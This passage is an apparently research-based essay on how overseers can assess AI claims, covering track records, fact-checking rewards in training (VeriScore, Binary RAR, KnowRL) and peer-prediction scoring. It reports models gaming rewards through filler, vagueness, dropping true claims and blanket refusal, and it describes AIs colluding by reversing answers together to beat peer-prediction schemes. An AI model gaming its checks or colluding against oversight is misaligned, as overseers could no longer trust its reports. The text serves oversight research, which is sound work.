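Random audits can also give a source a reason to be careful about every claim. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes an experiment in which forecasters predicted what a trusted researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, would conclude about a set of historical claims. One was that pre-industrial Britain's legal climate favoured industrialisation more than continental Europe's did. She evaluated only a random subset, and the forecasters didn't know which claims would be in it, so they had a reason to give their best estimate for every claim.

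Forecasters recruited through forecasting and related communities predicted Van Nostrand's conclusions well. But money spent on them produced only about 72% as much value as the same money spent on her own research, and paid online workers did worse than her own initial guesses. Having forecasters predict an expert's conclusions is therefore more promising when the expert's time is scarce than when money is. The method also rewards forecasters for predicting the expert's mistakes. Reciprocal scoring shares this weakness, since it rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say.

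An audit can't help with claims that are impossible to check, such as what sales would have been without a price cut. For some forecasts, the overseer can at least add questions that will resolve sooner, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did by including questions about the next few years as well as about 2100.

### How large and how recent a record must be

An overseer needs a longer track record the closer the AI's accuracy is to the break-even probability. If that probability is 75% and the AI has been right 90% of the time, about 40 independent claims are enough to put the whole 95% confidence interval above 75%. If the AI has been right 80% of the time, it takes about 300. An overseer who checks five claims a day would need two months to check 300.

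These figures assume that errors are independent, but errors often aren't. If an AI misreads one table in an annual report, ten claims based on that table may all be wrong. Suppose the 70 checked claims came from seven documents, ten from each, and errors within a document had a correlation of 0.2. By the usual formula from survey statistics, the 70 claims then count as only 70/(1 + 9 × 0.2) = 25 independent claims. The 95% interval for the AI's accuracy widens to between 67% and 95%, and the overseer can no longer be confident that the accuracy is above 75%.

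*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examines the same problem for expert panels. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 calibration questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, because many asked about the same quantity in different regions or periods. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them carries more information than about 15 independent ones. Overseers should therefore spread their checks over many documents and topics.

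Comparing several sources also takes more questions than analysts have often used. Cooke originally recommended 8 to 10, while Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15. Even 16 can be too few. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights using every possible set of 13 of the 16 calibration questions. Seven of the experts got all of the weight with some sets and none with others.

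A record also goes out of date when the developer replaces the model. Newer models have already superseded the three strong models Zheng and Zhang tested in July 2026. A new version may be better on average but worse on the type of claim the overseer cares about, and changing its instructions or search tools can matter as much as changing the model. The main record should therefore come from the version in use, with the same tools and on the same kind of task.

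Goldman suggests that people who learned from proven experts probably have comparable expertise. Similarly, an old model's record is some evidence about its successor, but it should count for less than the successor's own record. Suppose the old version was right on 255 of 300 claims, or 85%, and the new one on 28 of its first 40, or 70%. If each old claim counts as a tenth of a new one, the combined record is 53.5 out of 70, or about 76%. Counting every claim equally would give 83%, which would hide most of the decline. The overseer chooses the factor of a tenth by judging how similar the two versions are, and should reduce it further as new results come in.

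If developers replace a model after six months, nobody can find out how accurate its one-year forecasts are while it is still in use, however much they check. An overseer can test a new model on shorter forecasts, or on events that happened after its training ended if it can't look up the results. Either way, the overseer is judging its long-range forecasts by its record on a different kind of question.

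## Penalising unsupported claims in training

An AI's track record helps an overseer decide how far to believe its claims. Developers can also change which claims the AI makes, by having a program check its claims during training and basing the reward on the results. If unsupported claims lower the reward, the AI should learn to make fewer of them, which would help even readers who never check or discount its claims.

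The checking program compares each claim with documents and returns one of three verdicts, but the reward used in training is a single number for the whole answer. Developers therefore have to decide how an undetermined claim should affect the reward.

### Three ways to score an undetermined claim

Suppose an answer contains S supported, R refuted and U undetermined claims. One design counts undetermined claims as failures, so the reward is the supported share, S/(S + R + U). A second penalises only refuted claims, so the reward is 1 if R is 0, and 0 otherwise. A third leaves out undetermined claims, so the reward is S/(S + R).

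Of the report's 100 claims, 60 were supported, 10 were refuted and 30 were undetermined. The table gives the report's reward under each design, before and after some changes the AI could make.

| Version of the report | Support share | Contradictions only | Undetermined left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.60 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Without the 30 undetermined claims | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Without the 10 refuted claims | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
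| Without either group | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Without the 10 refuted claims, but with 100 inventions that nobody can check | 0.32 | 1 | 1 |

Under the support share, the AI earns a higher reward by dropping all 30 undetermined claims, although 18 of them are true. Under the contradiction rule, it earns no reward until it has removed all ten refuted claims, and then it earns the full reward. The undetermined claims don't affect that reward, and adding 100 invented ones wouldn't either.

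In real training, the AI writes its answer before it knows the verdicts. If the reward is the support share, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the current share. The earlier example's claim was 90% likely to be true but had only a 0.18 chance of being supported, so adding it would lower the score. Suppose the AI is only 70% sure of a claim about a film star, but the check finds support for 95% of true claims of that kind. This claim has a 0.67 chance of being supported, so adding it would raise the score. The support share therefore favours claims that are easy to confirm over claims that are likely to be true.

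Under the contradiction rule, the risk of a penalty depends on each claim's chance of being refuted. If that chance is 2% for every claim, independently, an answer with 30 claims has a 55% chance of containing no refuted claim, and an answer with 10 claims has an 82% chance. This rule therefore also favours short answers, and it discourages any type of claim that checks sometimes refute. Only claims that no available document could contradict carry no risk of a penalty.

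### VeriScore reward and Binary RAR

The best-known reward of the first kind uses VeriScore, the method for scoring long texts that Song and colleagues published in 2024. Rewarding the support share alone would give full marks to a single safe sentence, so developers usually add other terms. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, give the reward as

S/(S + R + U) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × relevance.

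The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards answering the question, as judged by a language model. The developer chooses the weights λ and μ.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, proposed the contradiction rule under the name Binary RAR, for "binary retrieval-augmented reward". They collected up to ten web pages for each training prompt in advance. When the AI answers, a search program picks the eight passages that best match the answer, and a language model checks the answer against them for contradictions. The checking model is instructed to give full marks to an answer with information that the passages don't mention, as long as they don't contradict it, although the paper's abstract describes the reward as going only to entirely correct output.

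Training also includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The AI is trained to maximise the average of

reward − β × D,

where D is the KL divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of its answers have changed, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the AI would do best to abstain on every question, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and always earns 1. That amounts to a confidence threshold of 100%. The penalty gives the model a reason to keep the answers it would have given before.

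Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on real user requests that called for facts. One version used a VeriScore reward and another used Binary RAR.

| Measure | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate in long texts | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval score | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
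| Average over ten tests of general ability | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

AlpacaEval measures how often a language model judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. Both rewards cut errors in long texts by about a third or more, but the VeriScore reward also lowered quality considerably. Chen and colleagues stopped VeriScore training after 1,000 steps to limit this loss, while Binary RAR training typically ran for 2,000. The extra training may partly explain why Binary RAR reduced errors more.

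On biographies, Binary RAR reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6). On PopQA, a set of short questions about well-known and obscure subjects, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When it had to answer every question, it was right about as often as before training (20.6% against 20.2%), so the training had not removed its knowledge.

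### What the error rate counts

The error rate for long texts counts some true claims as errors, which matters a great deal here. Chen and colleagues retrieved ten short passages for each claim's subject and counted the claim as an error unless the passages supported it, even if the claim was true and the passages just didn't mention it.

In the biographies, the number of unsupported claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0. The paper concludes that the model filtered out uncertain statements and kept well-founded ones. That is plausible, but the data don't show how many of the roughly 16 missing claims were true. If the passages used to check the claims left out many facts about little-known people, the model may have dropped much accurate information without changing the count of correct claims.

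The same figures suggest that the contradiction rule affects undetermined claims more than the 100-claim example implies. A model can't predict which of its invented dates a web page will contradict, so it may learn to omit invented dates in general. Separate counts of refuted and undetermined claims would have shown the extent of this effect, but Chen and colleagues didn't report them.

### Two differences at once

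VeriScore reward and Binary RAR differ both in how they treat undetermined claims and in whether an answer can earn partial credit, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that combines the stricter rule from each. An answer's claims earn 1 if the reference material supports all of them and 0 otherwise, and the reward includes deductions for bad formatting and low information density. The 100-claim report would get 0 for its claims until both the refuted and the undetermined ones were removed.

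| | Partial credit | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Undetermined claims count as failures | VeriScore reward | 1 only if every claim is supported |
| Only refuted claims count as failures | Share of claims not refuted | Binary RAR |

In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues tested the share of claims not refuted, (S + U)/(S + R + U), as a reward. The model exploited it by adding true but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. The 100-claim report, for example, scores 0.90, and adding 100 safe, true claims raises its score to 0.95 even though all ten errors remain. Under an all-or-nothing rule, adding true claims cannot offset a contradiction.

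The paper also tests two other variants. One gave a reward of 1 if at least about half of the claims were supported and 0 otherwise, and it still lowered answer quality. The other had the Binary RAR checker rate answers from 0 to 10, and the model learned to write in styles that the checker rated higher. These results suggest that ignoring undetermined claims is not enough to protect quality, and that judging the whole answer at once helps. But the paper doesn't test the strict all-or-nothing reward under the same conditions, so its results don't show how much the treatment of undetermined claims contributes.

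Binary RAR can also teach a model to get its reward by giving very short, uninformative answers. This happened in one experiment when β was 0.001, and raising β to 0.003 prevented it. The main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without the same collapse, while the run with a smaller model used 0.003, so developers probably have to find the right value of β by trial and error.

All-or-nothing rewards can also waste training effort. If only one answer in ten is free of contradictions, there is a 43% chance that all eight attempts at a prompt fail. GRPO, the training method used here, then has no differences in reward to learn from, even if some attempts had one error and others had twenty.

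### Weaker results in later comparisons

Luo, Peng and colleagues trained five models with both rewards and found much smaller gains. Across five sets of long-form questions, the average support share for Qwen3-8B was 60.2% before training, 60.3% with the VeriScore reward and 62.7% with Binary RAR. On biographies, the share fell slightly with both rewards, from 30.7% to about 29.7%. Chen and colleagues had reported a rise from 23.8% to 54.2% on biographies with Binary RAR. The two teams used different checkers and evidence, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

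For another model, Llama-3.1-8B, both rewards left the support share at about 63% but raised recall from 68% to about 81%. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number expected for that type of question, capped at 100%. The trained model therefore made more supported claims, but about the same proportion of its claims were unsupported.

Luo and colleagues got better results by teaching models to filter their own reasoning. They scored each step by the share of its claims that a web search supported and labelled it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to rely only on the reliable steps, and the models learned to produce both the labels and the shorter answer. After further training with a larger model as teacher, the share of Qwen3-8B's claims that were supported rose from 60.2% to 69.7%, while recall fell only from 79.4% to 76.8% and answers became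 63% shorter. Cutting this much text doesn't have to lose much supported information, but the labelling still counts undetermined claims as failures, so the models could learn to remove true ones.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) independently tested five training methods, not including Binary RAR, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same tests and checker throughout. None of the resulting models was clearly more factual than the original. This is a reason for caution about published gains, but it isn't conclusive evidence against the methods, because the study trained each one only once, adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and gave the method based on VeriScore about a tenth of its original training.

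One of the five, KnowRL, shows how a reward for abstaining can backfire. It gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. An answer that is right with probability p earns 3p − 1 on average, so refusing earns more whenever p is below 2/3. On 500 hard factual questions, the version its developers released refused 93% of the time, up from 10% before training, and the number it got right fell from nine to two. But its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because the measure excluded refusals.

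### Filler claims

Amatya and colleagues also found that many of the long answers included filler claims, which are true and supported but don't address the question. When they asked one trained model for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it replied that it had no information about him. It then explained that garden designers consider the climate and soil, and named some famous designers. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality and 0 for relevance. Another answer, about Rangi Te Kanawa, turned into an account of the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

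The researchers trained the model that wrote these two answers with a method they call FactGRPO, whose reward is based on VeriScore. The reward's main term is S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. An answer with 5 supported claims out of 10 gets 5/11, or 0.45. Adding 20 true but irrelevant claims raises this to 25/31, or 0.81. A bonus for relevance adds at most 0.1, too little to offset this gain. The researchers left the bonus out when they trained this model, but adding it in a second run made no measurable difference.

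Filler appeared in 36% to 46% of the biographies from methods that wrote at length. That range probably overstates the problem, because two human reviewers who checked "irrelevant" labels confirmed only 55% of those they agreed on. FactGRPO's reward clearly fails to discourage filler, but its rate was at the bottom of the range, at 36%, so these figures don't show that the reward made filler more common.

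A model can also make its claims safer by being vaguer. Chen and colleagues found that their VeriScore-trained model tended to write general, trivially true statements, while the Binary RAR model gave details. "She was born in the nineteenth century" is much easier to support than an exact date, but both count as one claim. A relevance bonus may not catch this, because a vague statement can still be on topic.

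### Leaving undetermined claims out

Excluding undetermined claims avoids punishing the AI for gaps in the evidence, but it also lets the AI fill its answers with claims that nobody can check.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this with a second AI that estimates whether claims are true. They also had the original model answer each training question eight times, extracted its claims and made a checklist of those that Wikipedia supported. One part of the reward is the number of checklist items an answer states correctly, divided by the number it states correctly or contradicts. Another part is higher when the answer covers more of the list.

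Claims outside the checklist go to the second AI, which learned only from supported and refuted claims. It still scores every new claim between 0 and 1, including claims that no search would settle. Undetermined claims therefore do affect the reward, through a guess based on what true and false claims looked like when the checker could settle them.

When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on these truth scores alone, the support share on one set of Wikipedia-based questions rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. On a harder set of questions, a judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 15.3% of the time. Adding the checklist rewards lowered the support share to 55.2%, but recall rose to 68.1% and the judge preferred the new answers 65.5% of the time. Rewarding coverage can therefore counteract the tendency towards empty text, but it substantially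 reduces precision.

A reward of this kind also needs a rule for answers that contain nothing to check. *FARCA* (2026) averages its factual score over the verifiable facts in the AI's reasoning and gives 0 if there are none. A variant in Li and colleagues' paper instead gives full marks for truthfulness to an answer with no claims beyond the checklist. The choice of rule can determine whether the AI earns the most reward by saying nothing.

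*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) adds the share of claims that a language model judges verifiable to the reward. An AI can no longer gain by switching to claims nobody can check, but it also loses reward for true claims of that kind, which is the main drawback of the support share.

### Free invention or empty text

The best argument for penalising undetermined claims is that the alternatives leave some inventions unpenalised. Suppose someone asks an AI about a village's schoolteacher in 1920, whom no document mentions. An invented life story contradicts nothing, so Binary RAR gives it the full reward. A reward that excludes undetermined claims doesn't penalise it either. Only a reward that counts missing support as failure gives the AI a reason to leave the story out.

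Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) show how well this can work in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, which describes a customer-support AI they built to answer questions about a company's referral programme. They first checked 8,680 factual claims that human operators had made in past replies. About a quarter lacked full support in the documents and records available to the AI, often because customer records were missing or incomplete. The operators may well have been right, but an AI that copied them would learn to make claims it couldn't verify.

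The core of their reward is p × (0.3 + 0.7c), where p measures how well the evidence the AI looked up supports its claims, and c is roughly the share of the operator's verified claims that the answer covers. An answer with p = 0.9 scores 0.27 if it covers none of the verified claims and 0.9 if it covers all. The full reward also includes terms for searching, following the company's rules and keeping answers to a reasonable length.

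In early tests, an AI rewarded on p alone made unsupported claims or had other serious faults in 24.8% of its answers, and met the customer's need in 61.8% of cases. Rewarding coverage alone raised those figures to 76.7% and 86.8%. The final version had faults in 8.6% of its answers and met the need in 71.5% of cases. A version trained to imitate a stronger AI met the need more often, in 80.4% of cases, but 13.6% of its answers were faulty. When human assessors reviewed live conversations, they found unsupported claims in 0.6% of the final version's answers and 5.0% of the imitation-trained version's.

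Stoianov and colleagues had several advantages that many overseers lack. The company controlled the evidence, and it used the operators' unverified claims to find gaps in its documents and tools. The AI could pass a conversation to a human when it lacked information. Customers lost little if the AI declined to guess when a bonus would arrive, but they could lose money if it guessed wrong.

The case against penalties is stronger where the evidence is incomplete. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. An AI rewarded for the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports would lose reward for the other three fifths. It would learn to repeat what Wikipedia contains, which is of little use to an overseer who can already read Wikipedia.

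An AI that honestly marks a claim as doubtful can still lose as much reward as one that states it as fact, because Chen and colleagues' instructions for extracting claims turn many statements with "may be" or "could be" into ordinary factual claims. This gives the engineer's AI a reason not to mention a possible crack in the bridge.

How much a penalty helps also depends on what readers would do with the unsupported claims. At the original stakes, an AI that leaves out the 30 undetermined claims prevents a loss of 18 for a reader who would have acted on all of them. For an overseer who already ignores such claims, leaving them out prevents no loss, and the overseer can no longer use them to decide what to investigate. Penalties are therefore more attractive for a product that millions of people use without checking than for a research assistant whose claims experts will examine.

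Developers don't have to treat all undetermined claims alike. Suppose 20 of the 30 undetermined claims are figures the AI could have backed with a page number, and the other 10 are forecasts. If only the figures count as failures, the report starts with a reward of 60/90, or 0.67. Dropping the figures raises the reward to 60/70, or 0.86, but finding supporting page numbers for all of them raises it to 80/90, or 0.89. The AI therefore gains most by supplying the missing evidence. It can keep the forecasts without losing reward but has no incentive to make them accurate, so the developer would need a separate way to score them.

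## Scoring claims against what others report

Peer prediction scores a report by how well it helps to predict what others report on the same question. Unlike Cooke's classical model, it doesn't need questions with known answers, so it can score forecasts before their outcomes are known, or claims about what would have happened without a price cut.

If two people see the same accident, their honest accounts will resemble each other because both depend on what happened, so someone who has read one can partly predict the other. An invented account usually doesn't help predict the other. A judge who knows nothing about the accident can therefore reward honesty, as long as the facts are the main thing the two accounts have in common.

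### The peer-prediction score

The simplest method rewards people for giving the same answer. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes a computer game in which two players label an image and earn points if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to earn points by writing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the exact species. Rewarding matches therefore encourages people to report common knowledge and discourages them from adding what only they know.

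Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a subtler score with three roles. The source gives the answer to be scored, and the target gives another answer to the same question. The expert, which can be a much weaker AI, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after reading the source's answer. The source earns

log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

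If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.5 to 0.8, the source scores log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. An uninformative answer leaves the estimate at 0.5 and scores 0, and one that lowers it to 0.2 scores -0.92. The AIs take turns as source and target, and each AI's score as a source is averaged over all the pairings. This rule doesn't penalize precise answers if the expert understands them. For example, an expert who knows that an Iberian lynx is a lynx can predict "lynx" from either label.

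Suppose two AIs answer yes-or-no questions, "yes" and "no" are equally common, and honest answers agree 80% of the time. The expert knows this and always expects 80% agreement.

| Source | Target | Agreement | Source's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 80% | 0.19 |
| Answers at random | Honest | 50% | −0.22 |
| Reverses every answer | Honest | 20% | −0.64 |
| Reverses every answer | Reverses every answer | 80% | 0.19 |

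An AI that lies alone loses a lot, but two AIs that both reverse their answers earn exactly as much as two honest ones.

### What the incentive theorem guarantees

The main theorem that Qiu and colleagues rely on assumes that all the AIs and experts start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no AI gains by being the only one to lie, and no other equilibrium gives any AI a higher average score.

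Training can exploit this even if the AI never thinks about the theorem. If the other AIs are honest, lying lowers the reward, so training makes lying less frequent. But the theorem does not cover collusion, in which several AIs change their answers together. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 similar methods and concluded that none fully resists collusion. Even methods designed to prevent it can't distinguish a group that reports honestly from one in which everyone reports the opposite.

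A second theorem drops the assumption of identical starting beliefs. If the AIs and experts are a large random sample from one population, no AI can expect to gain more than a small amount, ε, by lying. Halving ε takes slightly more than twice as many participants. More experts help because a lie designed to mislead one is less likely to work on the rest.

Both theorems are about whether an AI reports what it believes. They don't guarantee that its beliefs are true.

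### Training and judging language models

To test the method in training, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then tried to undo the damage without using any correct answers. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from 85 fields, and a model with only 135 million parameters served as the expert. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs to prefer the high-scoring answer.

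This restored most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than asking a language model, even one with 7 billion parameters, to judge each answer directly. However, three of the four copies were honest, so an honest answer was usually scored against other honest answers.

The method's advantage was largest when the expert was much weaker than the models it was assessing. Language-model judges did worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size. The researchers attribute this to a weak expert having to rely on the source, whereas a strong one can work out the answer alone and learns little from the source. A misleading answer therefore does more damage to a weak expert's prediction and lowers the source's score more.

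This also means that a stronger expert can make the method worse. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter model that judged answers directly achieved 0.24. If an overseer's trusted model is nearly as capable as the AI under review, asking the trusted model for a verdict would probably work better.

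Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy across topics was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where models tended to score higher on topics they were less accurate about. This suggests the scores may be unreliable for claims about obscure facts. The answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long and mostly reasoning, which may explain why the scores worked better in fields where a correct answer follows from a chain of steps.

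The researchers also varied the number of deceivers among four copies of the same model. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the copies were deceptive. With a smaller expert of 0.36 billion parameters, honest answers still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. The overseer therefore needs either reason to believe that most of the AIs are honest or an expert weak enough to compensate for the lack of an honest majority.

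### Predicting another group's forecast

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to human forecasters. It proposes dividing people with strong track records into separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to try hard and forecast well, each person's best prediction of that median is their own best estimate of the truth.

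They tested this on questions that did have answers, so that they could measure accuracy. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten figures for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. The researchers told one group that prizes would go to the most accurate forecasters, and a second that prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A control group had no incentive to be accurate.

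On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the panel, and −0.34 for the control group. The first two groups were statistically indistinguishable, and both did clearly better than the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, people rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than those rewarded for accuracy (−0.51 against −0.61).

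This is good evidence that people will work for a reward that depends only on other people's forecasts. But as Lehmann points out, the participants were predicting superforecasters, not a group like themselves. They may well have assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth, which gave them a stronger reason to look for it. The superforecasters were competing for prizes based on real outcomes. An overseer who has several AIs of equally doubtful reliability predict each other has no comparable group to score them against.

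A second study used the method for questions that nobody can ever settle. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The researchers asked what would happen if each policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. Asking only for deaths "if there is a mask mandate" would have been misleading, because governments are more likely to order masks when many people are dying.

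The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for effects in 2020 and 0.85 for effects in 2021. Karger and colleagues see this as a sign that the method gives stable results. The agreement is weaker evidence that the results are right, because the forecasters were paid to agree and could read the same epidemiological models. Their median forecast for deaths in 2020 without new policies was 280,000, and the actual number was about 379,000.

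Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to the forecasters' top-ranked single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a commentary on the study, argues that even a close match with later research would have proved little, because forecasters could find the best-known paper on the subject and repeat its results.

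In an anonymous survey after the tournament, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They estimated the average difference at only about 15%, but they had been chosen for their skill and good faith.

### Agreement on a lazy answer

Karger and colleagues illustrate the main weakness of their method with an example in which three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. They win a prize only if their answers all match.

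All three answering 500 million is an equilibrium, but so is all three answering 0. If Bob and Charlie are going to say 0, Anna would lose the prize by doing the work and saying 500 million. The organiser doesn't know the right answer, so they can't tell which equilibrium the group has reached.

The proposed solution is to include someone who always does the research. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna will research the question whatever they do, and expect their own research to lead to the same answer, they can win only by doing it too. They don't need to know who the diligent member is. For an overseer of AIs, one participant known to be honest and careful could improve the behaviour of all the others. Finding that participant is much of the original problem, though it may be easier than checking every claim.

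Forecasters may also keep quiet about evidence they expect the other group to miss. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. Fifty copies of one AI wouldn't have independent chances, and if they all search the same way, the chance that they all miss the article stays close to 90%.

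This problem especially affects warnings. Suppose only one AI has seen a photograph that shows a crack in a bridge, and the expert initially gives a 5% chance that another AI will report a crack. If the first AI's warning raises that estimate to 70%, and the other AI reports no crack, the first AI loses log(0.95/0.3), or 1.15. If the expert knew that nobody else had the photograph, it would hardly change its estimate, and the warning would earn about 0. Either way, the AI gains nothing by reporting what the engineer most needs to know.

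People sometimes exploit these schemes. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which participants played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than honest ones, while a group that received a fixed payment was more truthful. The game made coordination unusually easy and truth-telling effortless, which favoured the fixed payment.

Peer-based rewards look better when finding the truth takes work. In another experiment that Lehmann reviews, participants guessed which of two boxes was the right one and could do extra tasks to get clues. Those paid according to other people's guesses did more of these tasks than those paid a fixed amount, but fewer than those paid for guessing correctly.

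Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend any of these methods yet. One reason is that many are so complicated that participants don't understand how to earn more. That may matter less for AIs, since training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, even if the AI couldn't explain the rule. For the same reason, training could lead AIs to a lazy or false equilibrium without any of them planning it.

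### Markets that settle themselves

In an ordinary prediction market, people earn money by moving a forecast closer to what happens. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that doesn't need an outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a small, fixed chance of closing, and the last forecast is used in place of the outcome.

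If the previous forecast was p, the new one is q and the last one is r, the new forecaster earns

r log(q/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Someone who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.17 if the market closes at 0.8, but loses 0.17 if it closes at 0.4. Repeating the previous forecast earns 0, so a group that gives the same number every time earns almost nothing.

A forecaster might still try to mislead the last forecaster, whose forecast will settle the market. Suppose someone's evidence puts a claim at 49%, but they could pretend to have evidence that puts it at 99%. If the last forecaster knows very little, they will believe this and also answer about 99%. Lying then gets the first forecaster a higher score than honesty would, because this kind of scoring gives more points to two forecasts that agree near 99% than to two that agree near 50%.

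Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by paying the last few forecasters a flat fee and scoring only the earlier ones. Several people with their own evidence then come after each scored forecaster, which dilutes the effect of any one lie. They prove that honesty is an equilibrium if enough forecasters receive the flat fee, everyone starts with the same beliefs, and their pieces of evidence are independent given the truth. However, everyone reversing their answers is still an equilibrium too.

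An overseer could also reserve the last forecasts for people or programs they trust. The other forecasters would then have to predict what these judges will conclude after seeing all the earlier forecasts. This seems the most practical version for overseeing AI, because it needs only a few trusted judgments per question and scores the AIs against a target they can't change by agreeing among themselves.

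The paper leaves experiments to future work, and tests of earlier designs are hard to interpret. According to Lehmann, one self-resolving market estimated the share of black balls in an urn as accurately as an ordinary market, but very few participants passed a comprehension test on the rules. In a study with 78 people, such markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

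### When the AIs share a mistake

The most serious objection to all these methods is that even honest and diligent AIs can believe the same falsehood because they learned from the same texts, and the score will reward them for reporting it.

Suppose a widely copied website gives the wrong name for a village's schoolteacher in 1920, and most AIs learned the name from there. The expert initially puts the probability that another AI will give that name at 0.1. When an AI repeats the wrong name, the expert's estimate rises to 0.8, and the AI scores log 8, or 2.08. A better-informed AI gives the correct name, which is in the parish register. If the expert infers that others will too, its estimate for the wrong name might fall to 0.02, and the AI would score −1.61 even though its answer is correct.

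Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed source can, in principle, help the expert predict other people's mistakes, just as someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. An AI that gave the correct name and mentioned the website's error could score well. But it would have to know about the error, and it would score just as well by reporting what the website says without correcting it.

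Adding participants doesn't solve this problem, because a large pool averages out the differences between AIs but leaves the mistakes that all of them share. Suppose a claim in a self-resolving market starts at even odds, and ten forecasters each have independent evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Together, their evidence justifies odds of 1,024 to 1, or a probability of 99.9%. If all ten are relying on the same article, it justifies only 2 to 1, or 67%. Forecasters who don't realise they share a source will still push the market to 99.9% and earn money for doing so.

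Shared mistakes also limit how much an overseer can conclude from agreement. Suppose a second AI checks the 30 undetermined claims in the report of 100, and confirms 90% of the 18 true ones and only 10% of the 12 false ones. At the original stakes, acting on the confirmed claims yields 16.2 − 3.6 = +12.6 on average, which is better than ignoring all 30. If the second AI has learned the same errors as the first and confirms 75% of the false claims, the result is 16.2 − 27 = −10.8. Using the second AI helps only if it confirms fewer than 45% of the false claims.

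The overseer should therefore choose AIs that differ in their training data, developers and available evidence, even if some are less accurate. A weaker model with access to the parish register may be more useful here than a tenth copy of the best model. Overlapping mistakes are also a concern when AIs review each other's research.

### Anchoring the scores to real outcomes

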